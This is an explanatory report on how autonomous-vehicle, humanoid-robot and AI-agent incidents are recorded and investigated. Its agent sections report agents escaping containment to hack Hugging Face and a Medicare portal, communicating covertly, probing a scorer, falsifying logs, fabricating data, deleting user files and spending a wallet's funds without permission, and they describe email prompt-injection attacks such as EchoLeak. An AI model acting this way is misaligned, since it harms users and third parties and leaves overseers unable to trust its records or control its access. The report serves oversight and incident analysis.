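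The state has now dropped the requirement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The state approved the new rules on April 28, 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. The table describes the main new measures, using the braking threshold that the department proposed in February:

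| Measure | What companies report | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Whether companies will agree on what counts as a malfunction |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle gets stuck | Whether it stopped for a good reason |
| Hard braking in tests | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more | Whether the car avoided a hazard or braked for nothing |
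| Police notice | An officer alleges a traffic violation | How many violations no officer saw |

Companies must also report their mileage in both testing and deployment, and crashes under the same criteria as the federal order.

Hard braking is the best replacement measure for comparing cars, because sensors can record it without relying on anyone's judgment. A car braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 0.6 seconds to lose 3 meters per second, so a brief tap doesn't count. But companies drive on different roads, and hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a car brakes to avoid a child.

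The system-failure rule depends more on the company's judgment. Industry commenters asked for it to replace disengagement reports, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. That is reasonable when a driver takes over to stop for lunch. But if the car misjudges a pedestrian's path while its hardware and software are running normally, a company might regard that as a limitation instead of a malfunction and not report it.

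The new measures could still fail to record a serious near miss, as the Uber crash in Tempe shows. The car had barely begun to slow when it hit Elaine Herzberg, and its operator wasn't watching the road. If Herzberg had stepped back just in time, the car would have driven past without hard braking or a takeover, and none of the measures in the table would have recorded the near miss. Finding it would have required searching the car's logs for people who came close to its path.

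### Humanoids on video

No regulator collects malfunctions or near misses for humanoid robots, so researchers have to find them elsewhere. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, assembled 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 company reports and 63 online videos. Two coders, Wen and a hired annotator, labeled each event and looked for precursors, meaning warning signs such as a slipping foot or a shaky grip. They found 241 precursors and sorted the events into twelve "accident modes":

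| Accident mode | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fall onto a person | 18 | 14.3% |
| Strike by arm or torso | 15 | 11.9% |
| Movement based on a perception error | 13 | 10.3% |
| Crush or pinch while handing something over | 12 | 9.5% |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | 8.7% |
| Contact with a swinging leg | 10 | 7.9% |
| Navigation conflict | 9 | 7.1% |
| Harm from a tool | 9 | 7.1% |
| Startled person | 8 | 6.3% |
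| Instability while carrying something together | 8 | 6.3% |
| Control or power fault | 7 | 5.6% |
| Mishap when stopping or restarting | 6 | 4.8% |

The list is useful as a set of things to test. For example, a startled worker who steps back off a platform might never appear in an injury record as a robot accident, because the robot didn't touch them. But the table doesn't separate injuries from near misses, so readers can't tell from it which modes are most harmful.

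The percentages describe the collection, and there is no good reason to expect the same mix in factories. Half of the events come from videos, which Wen selected partly for a clear view of the robot's movement and of people nearby. A viewer can easily see a fall on video but not a delayed signal inside the robot, which may help explain why problems of motion and balance make up 29 percent of the precursors and internal system problems only 6 percent. The companies and laboratories that posted the videos also chose which failures to show.

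Stopping and restarting make up the smallest group, under 5 percent of Wen's events, but many serious accidents with factory robots happen when a machine restarts during maintenance. Humanoids may differ from factory robots in this respect, or this selection may greatly undercount such events if companies seldom post videos of someone clearing a jam.

The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 for precursors, which suggests that two people can spot the same warning signs in the same material. Their agreement can't correct for the choice of material, and both coders knew how each event ended because they followed it through to the hazard. A harder test would stop the videos before the outcome, include some that ended safely, and ask the coders to predict how each one ended.

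That test matters because Wen wants robots to use precursors to estimate the chance of an accident as they work. The proposed formula is

*P* = (1 − *e*^(−*cq*)) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*m* − *b*))),

where *m* is the number of different kinds of precursor in a short period, *q* is how often precursors occur, and *a*, *b* and *c* are adjustable values. The estimate rises as warning signs accumulate, and the robot becomes more cautious. With three different precursors, the model puts the chance of an accident at about 80 percent.

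The dataset can't confirm that figure, because it includes only sequences that ended in a hazard. About 73 percent of the accidents had at least two overlapping precursors, which would be 73 out of every 100 accidents. If the robots also recovered safely from 27 other overlaps, then 73 percent of overlaps led to an accident. If they recovered from 7,227, only 1 percent did. Wen's events are equally consistent with both cases, but stopping at every overlap would be sensible in the first case and would make a robot nearly useless in the second.

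Wen presents the settings as a way to show that the method is feasible and leaves tuning them for particular robots and tasks to later work. That tuning would need data on slips that robots recovered from as well as on falls. Manufacturers could record both automatically, as Intuitive does with its alerts and its total number of operations.

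## How well are AI agents that act through software covered?

AI agents that act through software already produce much of the record that robots lack, because they work mainly by reading and writing text. An agent receives instructions, sends commands to other programs, reads the results and often writes out its reasoning. Its developer can store all of this and search it months later for failures that nobody noticed at the time. But the logs usually stay with the developer or the customer, and little of their content reaches public databases.

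Outsiders may also see no sign of a failure. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant used a flaw in the booking system to remove a stranger from the list. The stranger would have seen that their place was gone, but nothing to suggest that an AI agent was involved.

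An OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal more than seven weeks before Axios reported what it called Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government about the break-in when the article appeared.

### What investigators need to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation to find out why an agent failed. It distinguishes three kinds of cause, and identifying each requires different information. The middle column below applies them to an invented case in which an agent pays a supplier's invoice into a fraudster's account.

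| Kind of cause | Invented example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: training, standing instructions and the code around the model | The code that screens emails for hidden instructions missed one | Standing instructions, system documentation, change logs, logs from the screening code |
| Contextual factors: the task, the tools and the information the agent used | A fraudster's email contained hidden instructions, and the agent could make payments without approval | The user's request, the email, the tool's permissions and errors |
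| Cognitive errors: flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The model treated the fraudster's instructions as the user's | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

One incident can have all three kinds of cause, and each suggests a different fix. "Cognitive error" means a flaw in an agent's behavior, without implying that the agent thinks like a person. The term would also fit the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software detected Elaine Herzberg in time but failed to predict her path.

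Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the information needed to explain why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Its written reasoning might show which happened, although a model's reasoning text doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

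Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include the exact model version, the tools the agent could use and a redacted version of the relevant logs. They also recommend that developers keep the full logs for investigators. But in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage altogether. If a customer discovers a failure after two months, the best evidence may no longer exist.

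### An AIID entry checked against the list

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the break-in with 12 reports and a timeline, which makes it one of the better-documented agent entries. It still lacks most of the information on Ezell and colleagues' list:

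| Information | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Activity logs and reasoning | No logs; a link to outside researchers' technical reconstruction |
| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol, plus an "unidentified" unreleased model |
| System documentation and change logs | None listed |
| Tools and permissions | A flaw in one internal tool, but no list of what the agents could use |

Three of the 12 reports are statements by the companies involved, one from Hugging Face and two from OpenAI. Richards and colleagues found that such statements are unusual in AIID.

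As with the Tempe crash, the entry does not link to the most detailed independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For that investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

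According to AIID's description, the models accessed test solutions, which suggests an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks (a contextual factor). The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers (a cognitive error). An engineer who read only the AIID entry might try to protect the answers better, but removing impossible tasks from the test could do more to prevent a repeat.

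The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the system factors are less clear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in previous training, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Testing his explanation would require training records.

Logs can also be wrong because agents sometimes falsify them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale, making it look as if they had run a different command. They showed no similar tendency to alter their written reasoning. A developer that wants a trustworthy record therefore has to store it where the agent can't access it.

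### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents, and how late?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini, most date from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The table compares one of these cases with three incidents that became public in other ways.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who made it public | Main evidence | Database entries found |
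|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21 | Company statements, transcripts that outsiders examined | AIID and AIM |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | Australian government, by September 24 | OpenAI's notice, government checks, official emails | AIID |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Earlier in the year | Outside researchers on September 4 | Posts recovered from the wiki's edit history | AIM |
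| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | OpenAI in mid-October | OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning | – |

(A database missing from the last column may still have an entry, because new entries can take time to appear in searches.)

The Medicare case has the most complete public timeline, thanks to almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the main steps:

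| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal during a research task | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government announced the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of that delay, including at least 29 after its own staff had documented the breach. The government was responsible for less of the delay, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

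The breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's logs. The company found it by reviewing billions of past agent runs, while the agency apparently noticed nothing until it read the email. Nobody could find past injuries caused by factory robots by searching old records in this way.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the breach as Incident 1707, with five reports. It doesn't show when an editor opened the entry, but it was almost certainly not before late September, because there was no public report to attach before then. The entry dates the incident to June 18 instead of June 19, probably because it was still June 18 in California.

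AIM recorded the Hugging Face break-in quickly. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated July 21, the day OpenAI identified its models as the source. But at least eight AIM entries up to September 6 cover the same break-in. New revelations kept the story in the press for weeks, beyond AIM's four-day limit for adding articles to an event.

These entries give different counts of the agents involved. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) describes a single agent. Three days later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describes two models. By September, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes thousands of agents, but it combines the break-in with the wiki episode. The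 counts differ partly because many copies of one model can run at once, so "two models" and "700 agents" can both be right.

That also makes it hard to decide what counts as one incident. AIID gives one incident number to the attack by 700 agents, and one to 53 instances in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted users' images to outside websites. But its *AI agent system developers* page lists two incidents for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reportedly deleted one user's files and another user's database. The OECD's AIM put similar complaints from several users into one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Separate entries are an obvious choice for a robot that injures two people in different cities. A count of agent incidents, however, could refer to copies of the model, actions, victims or underlying faults, and a researcher needs to choose one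 before comparing totals.

### Can developers report on themselves?

Developers' disclosures can explain far more than news reports. In the cryptocurrency case, OpenAI's account describes how the model questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, then reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned and went ahead. A journalist who traced the payment could have established that money had moved, but not the reasoning that led to it.

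Developers also disclose failures that would not qualify as AIID incidents. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on September 16. They include attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data during training or evaluation, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If nobody relied on the fabricated data, there may have been no harm or near harm to record. These cases resemble the malfunctions in surgical robots' logs.

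However, the developer chooses what to publish, and the wiki episode shows how much this can leave out. OpenAI disclosed it only after outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had regarded the episode as similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. The field does lack a standard, but that isn't a reason not to tell the people who ran the wiki.

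A developer can also withhold details that would help others match its report to an event. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI didn't name the website, so an AIID editor who received a separate complaint from a health agency couldn't tell whether the two reports described the same event.

The published cases are probably a tiny part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior in September. Even if only 10,000 of them were OpenAI's, its 19 published cases would be about 0.2 percent of that number. Many of the rest may be trivial or duplicates, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

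Counting disclosed incidents can also make more open developers look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it had described more individual cases in enough detail for METR to include them, not because its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Similarly, OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, possibly because it reviewed those months most closely. The pattern may also reflect a real improvement, since OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

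Independent investigators can reduce the problem if they have access to the logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information, and the later compromise of its own systems was out of scope. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. The criticism is fair, though in six days with the transcripts the investigators still produced a better causal account than any robot entry in AIID provides.

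METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until that happens, developers' disclosures are most useful for learning how a known failure happened. News reports and outside researchers are still needed to find failures that a developer missed or chose not to publish.

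### Robots run by language models

A robot can also be an AI agent. In such a machine, a language model might interpret a spoken request and choose the next action, while other software moves the joints. If the robot spills hot soup on someone, an investigator needs the agent's log as well as the kind of physical record that Winfield and colleagues proposed for robots:

| Possible explanation | What the agent's log would show | What the physical record would show |
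|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the request | The request and the wrong choice of action | A normal movement |
| The gripper slipped | A correct command | The loss of grip |
| The person moved while the model was choosing an action | When the model received its last image and when it answered | Where the person was when the arm moved |
| Someone took over by remote control | No matching command from the model | The operator's command, if the robot stored it |

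The agent's log alone could show a spill but not the gripper slip that caused it. If the agent misunderstood a request, its movement could still look deliberate and well executed to someone who had only the physical record.

The two records also need a common clock. If their clocks differ by half a second and the arm moves at 1 meter per second, an investigator could be wrong by half a meter about where the hand was when the model sent its command. The investigator could then confuse a late command with a correct one.

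If a robot maker rents its language model from an AI company, the AI company may have the prompts and answers while the robot maker has the sensor data. The robot might overwrite its data within a day, and the AI company might delete its logs after a month, so an injured customer who waits six weeks to complain could find both gone. Their contract would need to require both companies to preserve their records as soon as either learns of an accident.

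No public entry in AIID or AIM appears to have both records. The entries on the humanoid in Xinjiang and the delivery robots in Chicago and Miami have neither, and they don't show whether a language model helped control the machines. The nearest public equivalent is the NTSB's preliminary account of the Waymo robotaxi in Austin, which covers both the car's movements and its exchange with a remote assistant.
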